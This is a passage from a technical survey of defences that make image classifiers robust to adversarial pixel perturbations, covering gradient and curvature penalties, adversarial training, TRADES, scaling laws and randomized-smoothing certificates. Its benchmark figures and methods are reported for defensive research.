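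*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) penalises the sensitivity of the scores themselves. It uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel value, whose Frobenius norm ‖*J*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gradient of the difference between two scores is at most √2·‖*J*‖ long, so to first order, no L2 change shorter than the margin divided by √2·‖*J*‖ can alter the prediction. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) shows that a loss with a Jacobian penalty is an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack, and supports this with experiments on MNIST.

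Jakubovitz and Giryes add the penalty in a second phase of training, after the network has already learned to classify. On MNIST, the penalty lowered the average norm of the Jacobian from 0.14 to 0.0315, which would make the first-order safe distance 4.4 times longer if the margins stayed the same. At perturbed images the norm was 0.055, three quarters higher than at the nearby images where training had reduced it.

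They report better results than competing defences against two attacks, and competitive results against a third. One of the three was the single-step fast gradient sign method, and AutoAttack did not yet exist. The method also requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, because it needs a gradient for each class score, which means ten gradients on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns the stability of explanations for predictions, still describes explicit Jacobian penalties as requiring substantial computation.

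### Penalising curvature

As the second-order expansion of the loss shows, a small gradient at the image is little protection if the gradient grows quickly nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore designed a penalty on the growth itself, which they call CURE. It compares the input gradient at the image with the gradient at a second point, a short distance *h* away in the direction *z* of the gradient's signs:

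‖∇ℓ(*x* + *hz*) − ∇ℓ(*x*)‖².

The experiment penalised curvature in only one direction, because penalising it in every direction would require computing far too many gradients. The direction was based on the gradient, which tends to point in directions of high curvature. Overall curvature also fell during training.

The penalty is zero for a steep straight line, yet it still produces robustness. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy can never be negative, so low curvature around an image the network fits well forces the slope there to be small. If the curvature is at most ν, moving against the gradient by ‖∇ℓ‖/ν lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2ν). This reduction cannot exceed the loss at the starting point, so the gradient's length is at most √(2νℓ). With a loss of 0.02 and a curvature of at most 1, its length is at most 0.2.

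After 20 epochs of CURE training (20 passes through the training data), a pre-trained WideResNet-28×10 had 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% accuracy under a twenty-step attack at 8/255. Both figures are about four points lower than those of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Each CURE step needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for adversarial training with a strong attack. Gradient masking seemed unlikely, because increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than the standard one.

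AutoAttack largely confirmed this. RobustBench lists the CURE network with 83.11% clean and 38.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It describes the architecture as a ResNet-18, but the clean accuracy matches the wider network in the original paper, where the ResNet-18 reached only 81.2%. The robustness is real, but CURE ranked 87th of 99 entries in April 2026, with robust accuracy 5.5 points below that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works by reducing curvature. Their experiment supports this explanation for much of the effect, though they suggest that higher-order effects may explain the rest.

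### Why activation functions matter

These penalties were thought to work poorly on larger problems until Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to the activation function, which each unit of a network applies to its weighted input. The traditional choice, ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the network piecewise linear, with sudden changes of slope. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slope changes gradually.

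A one-unit network with score *a*·σ(*wx* + *b*), where σ is the activation function, illustrates the problem. The slope with respect to the input is *aw*·σ′(*wx* + *b*), and changing *b* alters this slope at the rate *aw*·σ″(*wx* + *b*). For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. If an image lies just on the flat side of the kink, the unit adds nothing to the penalty, even though a tiny change to the image would switch it on at its full slope. The penalty also provides no information about which way to move the kink. With SiLU, the unit already has some slope near the bend, and σ″ indicates how to reduce it.

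Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this by replacing the activation functions in a pre-trained ResNet-50, briefly retraining each version, and then training it further for 50 epochs with either a gradient penalty or adversarial training. They used the same recipe throughout. AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet gave these results:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
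| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one with adversarial training. The collapse in clean accuracy shows that the penalised ReLU network failed to train properly at this penalty strength. A weaker penalty might have avoided the collapse, but it would also have done less to make the network smooth. Without an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, even networks with smooth activations crashed, which may explain some of the earlier failures.

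Finlay and Oberman got useful robustness from ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Their shortcut compares the loss at two separate points, so it can detect a kink between them that an exact derivative at the image would miss. CURE also compares separate points. This could be why both methods worked better than expected from the table, though the smaller dataset may also have helped.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. It lists GELU in ViT-Base and DeiT3 and SiLU in EVA-02 and EfficientNet, while ResNet101 remains piecewise linear. More smoothness does not always improve robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the best robustness when the largest absolute value of the activation's second derivative, |σ″|, is between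 4 and 10, well above the values of about 0.8 for standard GELU and 0.5 for SiLU.

### The penalty on ImageNet

For their main experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, an image network, with GELU activations. They penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient, not the squared norm, weighting the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the first-order increase in loss at 4/255 by 1.2. Dividing both weights by 0.8 gives the first-order worst-case loss for a budget of 6/255, so they in effect trained for a larger attack than the one they tested.

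| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The ordinary network has the same smooth activations and no robustness, so smooth activations help only when combined with the penalty. With the penalty, the network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components changed the success rate by only 0.02 points, which makes an undetected weakness less likely.

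A training batch with the gradient penalty took 1.85 seconds, 37% less than the 2.94 seconds for adversarial training with three attack steps. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. Adversarial training with a single attack step needs about four passes through the network per batch, while the gradient penalty needs five. Single-step training often collapses, as it did on the Swin Transformer, but newer versions are more stable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 79.81% clean and 42.43% AutoAttack accuracy for one of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

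Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried their penalty in that setting, on a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18. The penalised network reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, while their adversarially trained version reached 69.81% and 42.05%. That baseline is weak, since RobustBench includes an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 with 79.84% clean and 43.93% robust accuracy, better than the penalised network on both measures.

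The ImageNet result still seems to rest on this one group's experiments. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) tests a different derivative penalty and finds a gain of only 1.04 ± 0.6 percentage points under a ten-step attack at 8/255. The method differs too much for this to count as a failed replication, and a ten-step attack is a weak test.

### Gradients that follow the edges of the image

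The penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks had very similar input gradients. Although neither was trained to respond to edges, both had large gradients along the edges in the picture, where brightness changes sharply. The correlation between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength was 0.56 for both networks, and −0.45 for the ordinary one.

To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network with a reward for matching the direction of the gradient of a likely class score to a map of the image's edges, and with no penalty on gradient size. The network reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, over 60% of the robustness of adversarial training. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

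A second version of the experiment makes that conclusion doubtful. Matching only the absolute size of the gradient to the edges again produced gradients that looked like the image, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust, so resemblance to the image was not enough. The successful version's gradients were also smooth across the image. The measurements of gradient size and curvature omit that network, so its sensitivity may also have fallen. A separate defence that trains for image-like Jacobians kept only 0.26% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. An edge map is also a crude approximation of human vision, since it includes background edges unrelated to the class.

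Other differences between the networks' gradients seem less important. Adversarial training left many more near-zero gradients in the green channel, but doubling the gradient penalty on green slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

### Where a penalty at the images is enough

The remaining robustness gap between the penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks comes from their behaviour away from the training images. At those images, both networks had an average gradient length of 0.31 and nearly the same curvature, 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. Along the direction of an attack, the penalised network's curvature rose faster, and so did its gradient length and loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.49% robust accuracy by applying the penalty at adversarially perturbed images instead, but they started from the adversarially trained network and again had to compute the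 attack steps.

The budget matters so much because doubling it doubles the first-order increase in the loss but quadruples the contribution of curvature. On ImageNet, a network with smooth activations came within 0.4 points of adversarial training at 1/255 and 1.2 points at 2/255, but was 4.5 points behind at 4/255. The comparison at the two smaller budgets somewhat favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network also came close at 2/255 to a network adversarially trained for exactly that budget. For budgets of about 2/255, a penalty at the images can therefore replace multi-step adversarial training with little loss of robustness, if the network has smooth activations or the penalty compares separate points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the penalty gives substantial protection, but adversarial training gives more.

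## Training experiments on perturbed images

A penalty at the training images does not directly control how steep the loss becomes a few levels away from them. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst point that an attack can find within the budget. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a minimum over the network's weights θ of a maximum over perturbations δ:

min (over θ) of the average of max (over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) of ℓ(*x* + δ; θ).

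The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds.

### One image in one training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten attack steps of 2/255 each, the common choice on CIFAR-10. With a picture of a horse, a training step in its basic form runs as follows:

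1. The program adds a random change within the budget. A red value of 120 might become 123.
2. It computes the input gradient and moves every pixel value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. If this direction stays upward for the red value, it goes to 125 and then to 127.
3. It moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. A third step would take the red value to 129, so it ends at 128.
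4. After ten steps, the program holds the perturbed picture fixed, computes the loss for the class "horse", and differentiates it with respect to the weights.
5. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

The program computes a new perturbation each time the same picture comes up, because the weights have changed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. They count work equivalent to 27 forward passes per image instead of three, and the ten attack steps account for 20 of the 27.

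### A fitting term and a smoothness term

In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) replace the inner maximum with the first-order approximation that underlies the gradient penalty. The objective then splits into a fitting term (the ordinary loss), which puts the class boundaries in the right place, and a smoothness term, which penalises the norm of the input gradient. With cross-entropy, the smoothness term equals ε/*p* times the steepness of *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. At equal steepness, an image with *p* = 0.1 therefore gets nine times the penalty of an image with *p* = 0.9.

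The full method goes beyond this approximation. If the gradient is small at the image but grows nearby, the later attack steps follow the growing gradient, and training lowers the loss at the point they reach. If the attack comes close to the true maximum, the loss at that point is close to the highest loss in the neighbourhood. Since the loss is never negative, it can vary only a little within the budget when that maximum is low.

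Helland and VanHoudnos compared the full method with its approximations on CIFAR-10, training each network for 15 epochs. Networks with gradient or Jacobian penalties were more robust than ordinary networks but less robust than adversarially trained ones, and they had the lowest clean accuracy. The comparison may be unfair to the gradient penalty because it used exact derivatives in a PreActResNet-18, which normally has ReLU activations. Combining exact derivatives with ReLU also failed for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on ImageNet.

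### TRADES and local linearity

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), keeps the two terms apart:

ℓ(*x*) + β · max (over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) of KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* + δ)).

Here *p*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the sum of *pₖ* log(*pₖ*/*qₖ*) over all classes. It is zero only if the two lists are identical. Suppose a network gives a picture of a frog a 90% probability of "frog" and 10% of "ship", and the worst perturbation changes this to 60% and 40%. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 5, the smoothness term contributes 1.13, so most of the total loss comes from the change in the prediction.

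The divergence does not depend on the correct label, so a network that classifies the frog as a ship incurs no smoothness penalty as long as its probabilities stay the same for all perturbations within the budget. Plain adversarial training trains the network to assign a high probability to the correct class on the perturbed image.

The two methods also smooth differently. The divergence is smallest at δ = 0, so its first-order term vanishes and its leading term is quadratic in δ. Helland and VanHoudnos show that this quadratic term limits the slopes of all the class probabilities, while the approximation to plain adversarial training limits only the slope for the correct class. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence has zero gradient at the original image.

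When Helland and VanHoudnos set β to 10,000, the smoothness term dominated so completely that their network classified every picture as a ship. More smoothing can lower robust accuracy even at moderate values. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 3 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES led to gradient masking under certain settings, which can make robustness tests less trustworthy.

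Helland and VanHoudnos also started from random noise and changed it without limit until each network assigned it to a chosen class. The images from adversarially trained networks looked like animals and vehicles. Those from ordinary networks mostly did not, and those from the all-ship network were meaningless. The TRADES network at β = 6 was the most robust, but its images were less recognisable than those from plain adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos judged the images by eye, so this is only weak evidence that smoothness and recognisable features need not increase together.

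A local-linearity penalty makes a different demand on the loss surface. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, ℓ(*x* + δ) would equal ℓ(*x*) + δ·∇ℓ(*x*) for every allowed δ. The largest gap between the two sides, γ, measures how far the surface departs from this. The loss under attack can be at most

ℓ(*x*) + ε‖∇ℓ(*x*)‖ + γ,

which is the first-order worst-case loss plus γ. Suppose that the clean loss is 0.2, the first-order increase is 0.3 and γ is 0.4. No attack can then raise the loss above 0.9. As with low curvature, a small γ protects only if the slope is small as well. TRADES is indifferent to whether the surface is straight or curved, as long as the predictions barely change. Linearity has a computational advantage, though. On a nearly linear surface, a few attack steps come close to the maximum, and gradient masking is less likely.

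### The leaderboard series

RobustBench lists the main advances on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, all tested with AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) encouraged local linearity during training. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added photographs from outside CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined extra data with a much larger network. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used images from a diffusion model, which generates them by gradually removing noise.

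| Work | WideResNet | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mądry and colleagues | 34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Local linearity | 40-8 | none | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
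| Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width. The TRADES network was trained with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, about 7.9/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first in April 2026. Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy since 2019, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds that robust networks have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

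### Separating loss, size and data

Most of TRADES's apparent nine-point gain over plain adversarial training on the same type of network came from other training details. In *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, Li and Spratling (2025) trained a WideResNet-34-10 with the plain method and reached 53.42%, while they list TRADES at 53.40%. One such detail is when to stop training, since their network lost 5.2 points between its best epoch and its last, more than half of the nine-point gap.

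Later loss functions have done better, but their advantage appears to shrink when data is plentiful. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) reached 57.09% on a WideResNet-34-10 without extra data, four points above TRADES. With 20 million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, it reached 67.73%, compared with 67.31% for the earlier *Better Diffusion Models*, which used the same network and number of images.

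Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data. With 100 million synthetic images, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 58.50% on a PreActResNet-18, 63.38% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% on a WideResNet-70-16. Without extra data, Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.3 points, from 56.82% to 57.14%, by replacing a WideResNet-34-20 with a WideResNet-70-16. Adding photographs raised the larger network's score by 8.7 points, to 65.87%.

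The photographs need not have human labels. Li and Spratling reused the extra data of Carmon and colleagues, which they describe as 500,000 unlabelled pictures with automatically assigned labels. The quality of synthetic images also seems to matter. A WideResNet-70-16 scored 4.6 points higher with the 50 million pictures in *Better Diffusion Models* than with the 100 million pictures of 2021, although the training recipes may differ in other ways.

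Wu and colleagues trained the same network for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of original CIFAR-10 and synthetic images, keeping everything else fixed, and tested it with a 40-step attack. Its accuracy under attack was 56.85% with only original images, 73.77% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.56% with only synthetic images. No change of loss function in the series has had an effect this large.

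These comparisons suggest that most of the progress since TRADES came from data and from networks large enough to use it. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy is much higher on training images than on new ones.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then declines, while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks, by contrast, often keep improving on test images long after they fit their training images. In Li and Spratling's experiments on TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images, robust accuracy fell from 18.17% at its peak to 12.27% at the end of training. The usual remedy is to keep the network from the best epoch. Li and Spratling chose this epoch by accuracy on the test images, a common practice that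 makes the reported peaks slightly too high.

They connect the decline to an uneven distribution of robustness among the training images. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall even if some images become more vulnerable, provided that others gain more. Attacks within the budget could fool a PreActResNet-18 on about 20% of its training images, while its predictions on about half of the images withstood a change twice as large. On about 14% of the images, no step of any length along the attack's direction changed the prediction. Some of these images had become unrecognisable to people, but the network still assigned the original class with high confidence. A network's predictions can thus be far more stable than a person's would be, which is another way smoothness can depart from human vision.

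To test the connection, Li and Spratling retrained a network with an additional penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. Robustness became more even, and accuracy under a 50-step attack was 55.95%, compared with 51.78% for plain adversarial training. But the penalty also makes the network smoother overall, so the experiment cannot show that evenness caused the improvement.

Their full method, instance-adaptive smoothing, perturbs the weights as well as the image. For each batch, the program computes a small shift *v* of the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then minimises the average of

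ℓ(*x* + δ; θ + *v*) + λ*w*‖*z*(*x* + δ; θ + *v*) − *z*(*x*; θ)‖²,

where *z* is the list of class scores and *w* depends on how much the two perturbations raise the loss for that image compared with the rest of the batch. In a batch of 128, the most vulnerable image has *w* = 1, the next 127/128, and the least vulnerable 1/128.

On a WideResNet-34-10, this reduced the drop after the best epoch from 5.20 to 0.36 points. Robust accuracy rose from 53.42% to 56.54%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. In separate fine-tuning experiments, stabilising the scores alone added 1.08 points and perturbing the model's weights alone added 1.84. Doing both added 3.04 points and took 18% more computing time. The joint smoothing of images and model weights evidently mattered much more than the adaptive choice of images, since weighting every image equally still gave a robust accuracy of 56.20%, compared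 with 56.46% for ranked weights.

Better regularisation can also replace some extra data. Combined with stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training pictures), the method reached 58.55% on a WideResNet-28-10. Carmon and colleagues needed half a million extra photographs to reach 59.53% on the same architecture.

### Scaling laws

Synthetic images make it possible to train a network without showing it the same picture twice. Bartoldson and colleagues used them to measure how robustness depends on the number of parameters *N*, the number of training images *D* and image quality. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images from seven generator settings. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero for a perfect match. The settings had FIDs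 between 1.65 and 35.54.

To these results they fitted the formula

*L* = *A*/*N*^0.24 + *B*′/*D*^0.23 + *E*′,

where *L* is the TRADES loss on test images and *A* is 6.69. The other two quantities depend on image quality: *B*′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^(−0.28) and *E*′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16. Larger networks reduce the first term and more images the second, while *E*′ remains however large both become. Poorer images raise this floor and reduce the benefit of adding more of them.

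For a network with 267 million parameters trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. More than three quarters of the loss would therefore remain however large the network and dataset became. A second fit predicts accuracy under a 40-step attack as 1.2575 − 0.7496·*L*, where *L* is the loss, which gives about 71% for this network.

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (*N*) and number of training images (*D*). Training takes about 7,822·*N*·*D* arithmetic operations, and with good images *N* and *D* should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the record network in *Better Diffusion Models* was too large for the number of images it trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size on more images, and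 reached 71.59% instead of 70.69%. Their record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million synthetic images, including repeats from a set of 300 million, plus some original CIFAR-10 images. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%.

With unlimited parameters and images at an FID of 1.65, the fitted values give a ceiling of about 84%. The ceiling rises to about 90% with perfect synthetic images, which have an FID of zero. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance near 90%, based on a small test in which some perturbed pictures no longer showed the labelled object. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, and about 700 million times what the formula gives for their record network.

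Diminishing returns are well supported, because the formula predicted the losses for two sets of images that the researchers had left out of the fit. The exact ceiling is much less certain, because no generator in the study had an FID of zero and 10³⁰ operations is almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. The conversion from loss to accuracy also fails for losses below 0.34, where it gives accuracies above 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula with a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87% with the same conversion. All these estimates apply to WideResNets trained in one way, so a better architecture or training method could change them.

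### Transformers

Wu and colleagues tested vision transformers instead of WideResNets. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, while a WideResNet applies small filters across the whole image. Transformers had done worse on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on too little data, so they trained the transformers with TRADES on the 50 million synthetic images from *Better Diffusion Models*.

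Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, slightly more than the 70.69% of the WideResNet-70-16, which has three times as many parameters. Training it for 6,000 epochs raised this to 72.52%, and the larger ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, with 95.76% clean accuracy. An epoch in this line of work usually means 50,000 images. If Wu and colleagues count in the same way, the larger transformer processed about 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, though from a smaller collection. Its 1.3-point advantage over that network would then more likely come from the architecture or the optimiser than from longer training.

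The optimiser matters a great deal for transformers. ViT-B/2 had 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for WideResNets, and 94.35% with Lion, a newer method. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. The 74.97% comes from Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack run, and the leaderboard did not list the network in April 2026.

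### Cheaper training

Postponing the attacks can save computation. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ordinary training for the first 20 of 100 epochs, which reduced training time by about 17%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, and robust accuracy stayed at 36.2%. Robustness fell when they used ordinary training for half of the epochs. But 36.2% is far below what plain adversarial training usually achieves, and their TRADES network reached only 19.61%, so the saving may not carry over to well-tuned training.

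Bartoldson and colleagues' formula suggests that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. Each prediction after training then takes less computation.

Memory is another constraint, especially for large pre-trained transformers. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) updates only some of the weights of a ViT-B, which lowers peak memory on CIFAR-10 from 6.55 GiB with full adversarial training to 5.58 GiB. A step takes 1.11 seconds, almost the same as with full adversarial training, because the program still computes gradients for all the weights.

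Avoiding adversarial training altogether would save much more. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that was never trained on perturbed images. The network makes random choices during prediction, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws at each step. The leaderboard admits only deterministic networks, so it does not include this figure, which comes from the developers' own evaluation.

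## Proofs of stability for individual images

Every robust accuracy on the leaderboard could still fall if someone found a better attack. A certificate removes this uncertainty for a single image. It is a proof that the model's prediction stays the same under every perturbation up to a certain size, called the certified radius and measured in a stated norm.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that if a model is wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong for all nearby images. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the model also classifies correctly. Robustness is also separate from ease of certification. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because an exact formula gives an image's distance from the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. An adversarially trained network may resist every attack even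 though nobody can prove it. Since exact answers are intractable for large networks, practical methods either accept loose proofs or use a classifier that makes proofs easy.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace the classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The original network becomes the base classifier, which supplies the votes. To certify one image:

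1. The program makes 100 copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classifies them. The most frequent class becomes the candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count it computes a lower bound *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate class. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
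4. If *p* is above one half, it returns the class with a certified L2 radius of *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16, compared with 0.64 for *p* = 0.9. If the classifier assigns exactly 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the candidate class, the lower bound is slightly below 0.99 and the radius is about 1.15. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, its typical L2 length on a CIFAR-10 picture is 28.

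Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by finding the worst-case base classifier. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers that give the candidate a probability of *p* at the original image, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ loses the most votes from this shift. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) away from the original image, and the candidate keeps its majority until the shifted image reaches it.

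This is the margin bound in another form. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote probability is a 1/σ-Lipschitz function of the image, however erratic the base classifier is. The difference between two such scores is then 2/σ-Lipschitz, so dividing the margin by 2/σ gives their general formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)), where *q* is the runner-up's probability.

A large radius requires strong noise. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on *p* is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95. But stronger noise also hides more of the object, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for an L2 radius of 0.5.

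### Abstention and the cost of sampling

A deployed classifier can predict with far fewer copies than a certificate needs, but it then abstains more often. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. The perturbation can't change which class would win a vote over unlimited copies, but it can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains.

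Predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, while certifying took 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. At 110 seconds each, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, which *RRISE* (2026) gives as the reason for seeking a faster method. Its method trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates the predictions statistically to obtain radii. Such calibration normally gives a guarantee across images similar to the calibration set, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image.

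### Denoising before the vote

The formula holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier recognises noisy images. An ordinary network isn't trained on such images and usually misclassifies them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee applies to the vote over the combined system, while the classifier itself remains as vulnerable as before.

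Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model learns to reconstruct images at many noise levels, called steps. Their method finds the step whose noise matches σ, rescales the noisy image accordingly, denoises it once, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. With no additional training, it reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. With the stronger noise used for a radius of 3, it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

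On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer reached 63.0% at a radius of 0.5, and 65.5% after fine-tuning on denoised pictures. A WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 63.8% with the same fine-tuning, so outside data contributes little to the result. Fine-tuning helps because denoised pictures differ slightly from the classifier's training photographs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch.

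Two further experiments suggest where the gain comes from. The researchers trained one denoiser only at σ = 0.5 and another across the full range of noise levels. On pictures with σ = 0.5, the classifier was 60.1% accurate with the first denoiser and 72.3% with the second, so training on other noise levels evidently improves denoising at this one. They also found that the usual many-step denoising gave sharper pictures than one-step denoising but often added details belonging to another class. A later sampler that takes many steps without adding fresh noise did better than one step. At σ = 1.0, it raised the accuracy of a WideResNet from 35.8% to 53.8%, though it needs 35 passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

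This method uses an ordinary classifier and does not require human-like features. But strong noise obscures faint pixel patterns, so the votes presumably depend on larger patterns that remain detectable. If so, even this purely mathematical form of smoothing changes which features determine the prediction.

### Why smoothing suits the L2 norm

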